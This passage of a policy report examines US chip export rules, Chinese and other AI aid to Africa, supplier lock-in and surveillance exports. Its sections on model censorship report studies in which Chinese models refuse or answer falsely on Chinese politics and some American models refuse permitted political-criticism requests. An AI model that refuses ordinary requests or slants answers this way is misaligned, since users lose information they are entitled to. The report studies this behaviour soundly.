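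Those plans went further than the November rule. In 2026 officials drafted a licence requirement for buyers in virtually every country, according to the trade publication Capacity, which added that the government might drop the idea. The final rule adds five countries and formally cancels the Biden administration's worldwide system, which was never enforced. However, a government that tolerates evasion could still face import restrictions or new licence requirements of its own under the rule, a threat that small countries will notice.

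The November rule does discriminate in the plain sense, because it treats two companies with the same business differently if one is headquartered in China. The defence is that a data centre usually can't see what a customer's model is for, so the customer's home country is one of the few things it can check. But the rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos on shopping sites and social media. American officials can evidently separate some harmless uses from dangerous ones, which weakens the case for treating every other Chinese customer as a risk.

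The rule's fairness depends largely on how much Chinese companies' rented computing power helps China's armed forces. The Bureau describes what such models could do, but much of the evidence about their actual use is probably secret.

Trump made his remarks in Shenzhen three days after officials made the rule public, and Business Standard noted the tension between opposing regulation and adding restrictions. The two policies are more compatible than they first appear, because the administration objects to foreign limits on American AI and is using its own restrictions to slow a rival.

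### What the controls mean for African buyers

Most African buyers do not need a licence. The older controls applied to roughly 40 countries, according to Capacity. A few of those are African, including Libya and Sudan, which are under American arms embargoes. The controls did not cover Zambia, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, and none of the five countries added in November is in Africa. A Zambian university that wants eight American chips is much more likely to be held back by a lack of money or steady electricity than by licensing rules.

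The Biden administration's system would have capped most countries, including most of Africa, at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips each between 2025 and 2027. Hardly any African country would have come near that number, but the cap might have discouraged companies from planning large data centres there.

The exception is a project that a Chinese company builds or uses. If Huawei wanted to buy American AI chips for Zambia's planned national data centre, the seller would need a licence, even for chips going to Lusaka. If the Zambian government bought and ran the chips itself, the seller normally wouldn't need one, unless the centre supplied Chinese companies above the new limit. Huawei would probably install its own chips rather than buy American ones. Zambia could then have a working data centre, but its engineers would learn different tools from the ones most AI developers use.

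The larger effect on Africa may be indirect. Developers in Uganda and elsewhere build on Chinese open-weight models. If an American rule reduces the number of advanced chips Chinese companies can rent, those companies may release new models later, or sell access to their best ones instead of giving them away. This could leave African developers with weaker free models. American companies could make up for this by publishing more strong open models.

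### What other governments offer

Several other governments have promised Africa more than the American programme has. Their figures measure different things, so they don't show which offer is most generous.

| Offer | Size | What the figure covers | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, export programme | 33 packages | Products for sale, with possible public financing | American companies, under American export law |
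| China, promises of July 2026 | 5,000 training places by 2031 | All developing countries | China chooses the courses |
| Japan, August 2025 | 30,000 people trained in AI over three years | Africa only | Depends on the course |
| United Arab Emirates, November 2025 | $1 billion | AI projects in Africa | Depends on the project |
| European Union, Global Gateway | €150 billion by 2027 | Investment in Africa of every kind, including roads and power | Depends on the project |
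| UNDP and DFINITY | Five countries | A pilot | The government keeps control of its data |

**Japan** made its promise at a conference with African leaders in Yokohama. It amounts to training 10,000 people a year for Africa alone, ten times the yearly rate Xi promised for the whole developing world. Each person could still benefit less from Japan's offer than from China's if Japan's courses are shorter.

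**The Gulf states** buy American chips with oil and gas money and also fund AI in other countries. The United Arab Emirates announced its $1 billion for Africa at the G20 summit in Johannesburg. That would equal a third of the Global Fund's target, and the UAE can decide by itself how to spend it. African governments will have to see how much comes as grants and how much as loans or investments that must earn a return.

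The European Union mostly funds infrastructure that AI needs, such as electricity and cables, rather than AI itself. It also has influence through its AI Act, because African companies that sell AI systems in Europe have to meet European rules.

**India** has so far offered attention and software more than money. Its February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in the global AI summit series to be held in the Global South. Guterres warned there that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", according to the United Nations (2026). India's best practical example, which predates the summit, is MOSIP, free software that a team in Bengaluru developed and that any government can adapt. Ethiopia and the Philippines run their national identity systems on it.

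A country that turns to India instead of China may still be offered Chinese models, however. In November, Indian critics attacked the AI company Sarvam for offering Chinese models on its platform, Business Standard reported. India has its own AI industry and a tense border with China, but some of its companies still find Chinese models worth using.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has a small project for governments that would rather not depend on either the United States or China. It and the Swiss-based DFINITY Foundation are testing AI applications that let a government decide where its data is stored. Five countries will take part at first, probably in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Sputnik's *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was relaying a report by Axios. It mentioned only American technology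 in its headline, but reported in the article that the project also aims to reduce reliance on Chinese technology.

One possible use is to analyse the medical records of 200,000 patients while the government keeps control of the data. This would suit Zambia, whose data law makes it hard to send such records abroad. UNDP plans to study cost, ease of use and where AI doesn't help, which is more than most of these programmes promise to measure. But the government would still rely on DFINITY's software, so the project replaces a large foreign supplier with a small one. The smaller supplier has less political power over its customers but may be less able to support them for decades.

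### How countries choose

Few developing countries choose one side. They tend to take chips from one place, models from another and money from any available source. An ITWeb Africa commentary on American chip rules recommends this approach and suggests India, Brazil and the Middle East as partners with more flexible terms. Brazil is now one of the five countries that need American licences, so it may have less to share.

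Kenya has gone furthest among African countries in working with all sides. The United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024. The same year, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion plan for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre. In July 2026, Kenya signed the founding agreement of China's new AI organisation, and a Kenyan centre joined the UN's training network.

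So far Kenya does not appear to have suffered for this. Its position is easier than Zambia's because more companies want to invest there and it can offer them reliable power. But the $1 billion is only a plan by two companies. Kenya would face harder choices if an American supplier insisted that a Kenyan data centre turn away large Chinese customers, which the November rule gives suppliers reason to do.

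Ethiopia has a similar mix with less American involvement. It runs its identity system on Indian software, has signed the Chinese agreement and has a centre in the UN network. Using free software kept down the cost of the identity system. Ethiopia could also change the code or hire another company to maintain it, which it couldn't do with a closed system from the United States or China.

Malaysia shows the difficulties that can come from relying on both Chinese and American technology. Its companies build on Chinese models, and its data centres depend on American chips. In July 2025 its government began requiring permits for anyone sending American AI chips onward, partly to reassure Washington. Sixteen months later the United States still imposed its own licence requirement.

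Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil have joined the Chinese organisation, but Singapore and Thailand, the other two countries on the American list, have not. Membership therefore doesn't explain the list as well as the stated worry about chips reaching China. The list still favours American companies in all five countries. A Malaysian ministry that needs computing power quickly can rent it from an American cloud company, while a local company that wants to own the same chips has to wait for approval from Washington.

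## Does the programme serve China's partners or China's influence?

The programme probably serves both. Partner governments get courses, equipment and free models they have asked for, and China gets goodwill, customers and support for its wording in diplomatic texts. Some of the critics' charges have much better evidence than others. Several Chinese models censor answers about Chinese politics, and at least one does so even when it runs on the user's own computer. Chinese technology seems to have made repression easier in African autocracies. Researchers disagree about whether Chinese money changes votes at the UN, and nobody appears to have tested whether AI training does.

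### The case that partners benefit

Governments keep asking for this help. Resolution 78/311 had 143 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. Brilliant Habeenzu of Zambia's technology ministry calls Chinese-led cooperation an important opportunity. Western money has been slow to arrive, and the Global Fund for AI still has no pledges. The Ugandan team that adapted Alibaba's Qwen to local languages can run its model without Alibaba.

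The best research on why governments choose Chinese suppliers is El Kadi's *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (2025). El Kadi, a researcher at Oxford, conducted 107 interviews in Algeria and Egypt between 2021 and 2024 with officials, engineers, students, and staff of Huawei and its competitors. El Kadi found that Huawei adjusted its training and investment to what each government wanted, rather than following a Chinese blueprint, and met little resistance from officials or the public. El Kadi once worked in Huawei's Algiers office, which helped with access and may have encouraged some sympathy, but not all the conclusions are favourable to the company.

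Chinese scholars go further. El Kadi describes an article by Wang Yiwei, published in a journal edited by the Communist Party's Central Committee, that presents China's Belt and Road Initiative as a new period of "inclusive globalisation" after one dominated by Western colonial powers. Some Western scholars are fairly positive about China's wider role in Africa. Even Carter and Carter, who criticise Huawei, write in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2022) that the emerging view among scholars is that Chinese engagement may be a net gain, and cite the American scholar Deborah Brautigam.

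### The case that China benefits

Lingua Sinica points out that "friendship" in Chinese diplomacy usually carries an expectation that friends will accommodate China's core interests. The Beijing Action Plan of September 2024 shows how this can work without an explicit condition. In it, African governments welcomed Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and China promised them 20 digital projects.

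The critics include African scholars. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday work, and calls this a "leasing of African sovereignty". Wairagala Wakabi, director of the African technology policy organisation CIPESA, argues that loans from Chinese state-linked banks make such systems affordable at first but leave governments dependent on the supplier for maintenance and upgrades.

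Yun Sun, a China specialist, told a US congressional commission that China trains African elites partly to show that Western democracy is not a universal value. China replies that the courses are only an exchange of opinions. Another complaint is that China offers its partners training instead of the resources they need. Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission has made much the same point about computing power, although he supports the Chinese initiative.

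### How hard is it to leave a Chinese supplier?

Changing suppliers is hardest in telecoms. A mobile network consists of thousands of masts, radios and switches, and engineers often have to replace many of them together because equipment works best with other equipment from the same company. The United States ordered its smaller operators to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, which regulators estimated in 2022 would cost nearly $5 billion. African operators would face the same kind of work with much less money.

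El Kadi explains how governments get into this position. A Chinese company supplies and installs the network, and a Chinese state bank lends the money on condition that the borrower spends it with Chinese contractors. An employee of Alcatel-Lucent, a French-American competitor, once said of his company that "if we die, it will be at the hands of China Development Bank". Chinese companies have also undercut Western rivals on price. Huawei entered Africa in the late 1990s with bids up to 15 per cent below theirs, and ZTE later offered 30 to 40 per cent less.

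It is safer to call Huawei the largest supplier in many African countries than to repeat the common claim that it built 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks, which El Kadi attributes only to "pundits". El Kadi's more useful finding is that Huawei trains local people but keeps control of its key technologies, so an Algerian engineer can learn to operate the network without learning enough to replace it.

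Moving to another cloud provider is usually easier, because the customer can copy its data. The difficulty depends on how much of the customer's software uses services that only one provider offers. A ministry that keeps ordinary databases on a Huawei cloud could probably move in months, but one that has built its identity system around Huawei's own tools might need years. Neither El Kadi nor Wakabi gives a cost for such a move in an African country, which is a serious gap in both sides' arguments.

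Open-weight models are the easiest to switch away from, because a ministry keeps the recordings and texts it used to adapt the model. It can use them to adapt an American or French model instead, and most of the expense would be staff time for testing.

American packages can also be hard to stop using. El Kadi recommends buying from several suppliers, training local specialists and negotiating as a region. Zambia has shown it can cancel a Chinese project before the money is spent, but removing a system that 500 government offices already use would be much harder.

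### What Chinese models refuse to say

Chinese law requires companies to censor AI. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and to pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public. By November 2025, providers had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026).

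*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five from elsewhere on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question up to a hundred times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

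DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Wrong answers are worse than refusals, because a refusal at least lets users know that something is missing. Pan and Xu judged about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers to be completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

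Poorer technology does not explain the gap, because the Chinese models came much closer to the others on 30 less sensitive questions. Language does not explain it either, since switching to English changed the results far less than switching from a Chinese to a foreign model. ChatGLM may have refused least because the version tested was older than the 2023 rules, or because it came from an academic background. Pan and Xu say their design cannot prove that the rules caused the censorship. CEIAS summarises their results as refusal rates of 30 to 60 per cent for Chinese models, a range that excludes ChatGLM.

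Pan and Xu accessed the models online, where a supplier can add filters that are not part of the model. A government that wants to run a model itself needs to know how much censorship remains without those filters. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1 and found censorship in the model itself. The censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's output, according to a summary of that research in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Poor countries are most likely to run these smaller models.

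But other Chinese models behave differently. *R1dacted* found that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 sensitive prompts, mostly those about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. This is encouraging for Uganda's team and others who build on Qwen, but a count of refusals misses evasive or slanted answers, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* calls "soft" censorship.

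Users can also retrain an open model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had trained to answer the questions DeepSeek avoids. A university in Lusaka could do something similar if it had the staff and knew what to look for.

A model that censors information about China does not necessarily take China's side on other issues. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting* (2026) tested how four models would vote on 5,555 resolutions that had divided the General Assembly. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of them. DeepSeek opposed 44.8 per cent and supported only 37.8 per cent, although China votes for most Assembly resolutions. DeepSeek's votes most resembled those of South Sudan, Palau and Micronesia, and Palau recognises Taiwan. These matches were loose, and a model's general tendency to answer yes or no affects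 them heavily, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that DeepSeek votes as China does.

### Faults in American models

American models have related problems, partly because they learn from Chinese text too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents relevant to the influence of China's state media in a widely used training collection. The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. The retrained model gave the answer more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 per cent of the time.

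The researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. In a second test, which used 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, the models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English. An African government that controls its newspapers might therefore influence what an American chatbot says.

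Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that the company set up, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent about five freer countries. Both averages include DeepSeek, so they don't describe American models alone. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests, which suggests the refusals result from design choices that companies can change.

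*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. Its tool for recognising censored Chinese text was 91 per cent accurate, so some individual judgements will be wrong, but the general finding agrees with the *Nature* research.

The faults are still not equal, because the Chinese government requires censorship and punishes companies that don't comply, whereas nothing in the research on American models suggests that Beijing manipulated them deliberately. On questions about Chinese politics, an American model is usually the better choice. The difference matters a good deal for a school history tutor or a newsroom, but hardly at all for a tool that identifies maize disease. Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, so a ministry should test the version it plans to use. It could start with the 145 questions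 that Pan and Xu have published.

### Do surveillance exports increase repression?

Huawei sells surveillance systems to some of the governments whose officials it trains, and "AI cooperation" can refer to both the sales and the training. The UN group's courses do not include surveillance systems. In 2023 China supplied 51 per cent of Africa's imports of surveillance technology, the European Union 22 per cent and the United States 3 to 5 per cent, according to China Observers.

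In March 2026, the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and the African Digital Rights Network published a report on smart-city systems in eleven African countries, including Zambia. These systems link thousands of street cameras to command centres, often with software that recognises faces and number plates. Wakabi, who co-edited the report, puts the total cost at more than $2 billion, including over $470 million in Nigeria and $456 million in Mauritius. He says there is no compelling evidence that the systems have achieved their stated purpose in any of the countries. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, the authorities have used them to identify and follow protesters and opposition leaders.

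Chinese companies supplied surveillance systems to all eleven countries in the report, according to the South China Morning Post. This is less surprising given that the report set out to map Chinese surveillance. The report warns that countries using these systems risk sliding into digital authoritarianism unless they adopt safeguards quickly, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Case studies like these show that governments have misused the cameras, but can't show whether the same governments would have been less repressive without them.

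*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially after domestic unrest. The study used 1,636 deals in facial-recognition AI between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. An earlier version did not find the same pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technology from China.

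The timing suggests local demand, since a government that faces protests seeks surveillance cameras and China is willing to sell them. The purchases also coincide with a wider decline in the buying country's institutions, but this doesn't establish that the cameras caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more repressive would probably buy cameras and weaken its courts in the same year.

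Carter and Carter tried to isolate the effect of the technology by comparing 84 Huawei projects in 32 African countries between 2000 and 2017, worth nearly $400 million, with experts' yearly ratings of internet filtering, shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for political posts. All four rose after Huawei transfers in autocracies, but none did in democracies. Autocracies received 81 per cent of the money but made up only about half of the yearly observations, so the number of autocracies in Africa doesn't fully explain their large share.

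They also tested for reverse causation and found that a rise in repression did not predict more Huawei transfers the next year. This makes their case stronger than a simple correlation would. It doesn't rule out local demand as an explanation, because a government could plan a crackdown and order the equipment for it before its ratings change. Experts who have read about a Huawei scandal might also rate that country more harshly.

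The size of the effect is doubtful. Carter and Carter say that a 50 per cent increase in transfers raises internet filtering by 26 per cent of the average gap between Africa's autocracies and democracies. That gap is 1.47 points on their scale, and their estimate is 0.008 points for each unit of transfers:

0.26 × 1.47 ÷ 0.008 ≈ 48

The reported effect seems to require an increase of about 50 units, whatever the unit is, rather than 50 per cent. This casts doubt on the effect's size but not its direction.

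Carter and Carter's data also apparently exclude many projects that a Chinese bank financed and Huawei built. The two phases of Smart Zambia, with Huawei as main contractor, cost almost as much as all 84 projects together, yet Zambia is not among the fifteen largest recipients they list.

Zambia does appear in their paper as an example of abuse. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei engineers had helped the government break into the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and police then tracked and arrested them. Huawei denied the allegations. If the report is accurate, Huawei staff took part in the repression, which goes well beyond selling equipment that a customer later misuses.

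The main scholarly reply is Gagliardone (2020), a paper for the South African Institute of International Affairs. Gagliardone found that greater Chinese financing had not made recipient countries more authoritarian or led them to copy a Chinese model of the internet. His findings conflict less with Carter and Carter's than they seem to, because he considered Chinese money for communications across all kinds of countries, and Carter and Carter also found no harm in democracies. He also warned about Huawei and ZTE's safe-city systems in places with weak regulation.

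Local politics therefore strongly influences what happens after a sale. According to the Institute of Development Studies, Malawi rejected a Chinese safe-city package, and Egypt adopted one from the American company Honeywell. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), also by Jili, treats both African demand and Chinese supply as important. However, Jili warns against romanticising African choice, because a government with a security problem and only one affordable offer does not choose freely. Similarly, MERICS' argument that governments use Chinese technology and pressure for their own ends explains why they accept them, but does not excuse the supplier.

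Wakabi says none of the eleven countries in the 2026 report has laws that adequately balance security with human rights. China's AI courses could help by teaching officials how to limit facial recognition. Published accounts of the courses mention ethics and governance, but not whether instructors taught this.

### Does aid or training change votes?

China has a clear reason to want African countries' votes, since they hold 54 of the 193 in the General Assembly. It is less certain that spending money wins those votes.

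In *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio (2024) measured how closely African countries voted with China in the General Assembly from 2000 to 2020. Countries that borrowed more from China moved away from it in their voting, while trade and direct investment brought countries closer. The researchers suggest that loans on commercial terms caused resentment once repayment became difficult.

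A weakness in the study's method makes its negative result less secure. Friendly votes might attract loans, so the method required a factor that affects lending but influences votes in no other way. The study used the size of a country's debt to China relative to its economy. But a heavily indebted government may resent China, or try to please it, whether or not it takes a new loan.

Earlier studies that Durif and colleagues review often found the opposite. A 2017 study found that commercial loans moved countries' votes closer to China's. A 2018 study found that China's cheaper aid tends to go to countries that already vote with it and do not recognise Taiwan, which would make the aid a reward for earlier votes. A third found that China rewards friendly voting with more trade, but only for a short time.

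Western donors do something similar. Kamanga's study of rich donors' aid found that how often a country voted with the United States overall was a better predictor of the aid it received than the size of its UN delegation. Siding with the United States on the votes Washington considers important brought little reward. *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (2025) cites research showing that both Chinese and World Bank aid respond to whether a country sits on the Security Council and how it votes there. Seeking influence through aid is therefore normal for a large power, which weakens the charge that China is unusual without weakening the charge that it seeks influence.

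Training is even harder to assess. China trains around 10,000 African officials a year in all subjects, according to *Chinese Agricultural Training Courses for African Officials*. The paper draws on course observation, curricula, and interviews with lecturers and participants, and it rejects the idea that the courses push a single "Beijing Consensus". Good Authority's *Does China actively promote its way of governing* reports that some lectures on governance even use American business-school texts.

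The Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* is harsher. Drawing on Chinese government files, it describes the training as a direct way to promote authoritarian governance. Both accounts could be right, because a course on irrigation differs from one on managing public opinion. But files and curricula only show what organisers meant to teach, not what an official from Ghana believed afterwards or how Ghana voted.

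The China Africa Research Initiative at Johns Hopkins University describes the farming courses more modestly, as a mixture of aid, trade and diplomacy. Officials learn from China's experience and may buy Chinese equipment, while China gets to know decision-makers. AI workshops that include technology companies fit this description well.

UN votes on AI are so far a poor measure of China's influence. Resolution 78/311 was adopted without a vote, and China and the European Union both backed the appointment of the Scientific Panel. The Lowy Institute's *Mixed report card* examined China's funding, staffing, voting and wording across the UN and found that China's contributions do not always bring it influence. On AI, China has had the most success with wording. Its phrases about capacity-building and equal opportunities are now in a UN resolution, partly because most governments already agreed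 with them.

### What would separate benefit from influence

A programme often wins influence because it is useful. If a Chinese system helps a clinic find tuberculosis, patients benefit, the health minister is grateful, and the ministry will probably consider the same supplier next time. Durif and colleagues' results fit this, since investment and trade seem to have won China more goodwill than debts did. China can also lose influence if a project is bad or overpriced.

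The conflict appears when a partner wants something that China opposes. Zambia's decision to stop RightsCon may be such a case, but the evidence doesn't establish the government's "fealty to China", as Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch calls it in *State interference and censorship at RightsCon 2026*. A fairer test would compare governments that received a lot of Chinese help with similar ones that received little, across many decisions on which China has a strong view.

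Researchers lack much of the information needed to answer this question. *China's Influence on Politics, Societies and Economies in Africa*, a review of research on China in Africa, calls for better data on whether economic cooperation improves people's welfare. For AI, the most useful documents would be contracts that state the price, who holds the data, and what it costs to leave. For cameras, researchers need records of who searched the footage, why, and with whose permission.

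The 5,000 training places that Xi promised offer an unusual chance to test the courses' effects. If more qualified people apply than China can take, the organisers could choose among them by lottery, then follow those admitted and those turned away for several years. Comparing the two groups' later work would show whether the training helped, while comparing the suppliers they recommend and the positions they take on issues that matter to China would show how much influence China gained. The UN could run the study with China's agreement, at little cost beyond the surveys.
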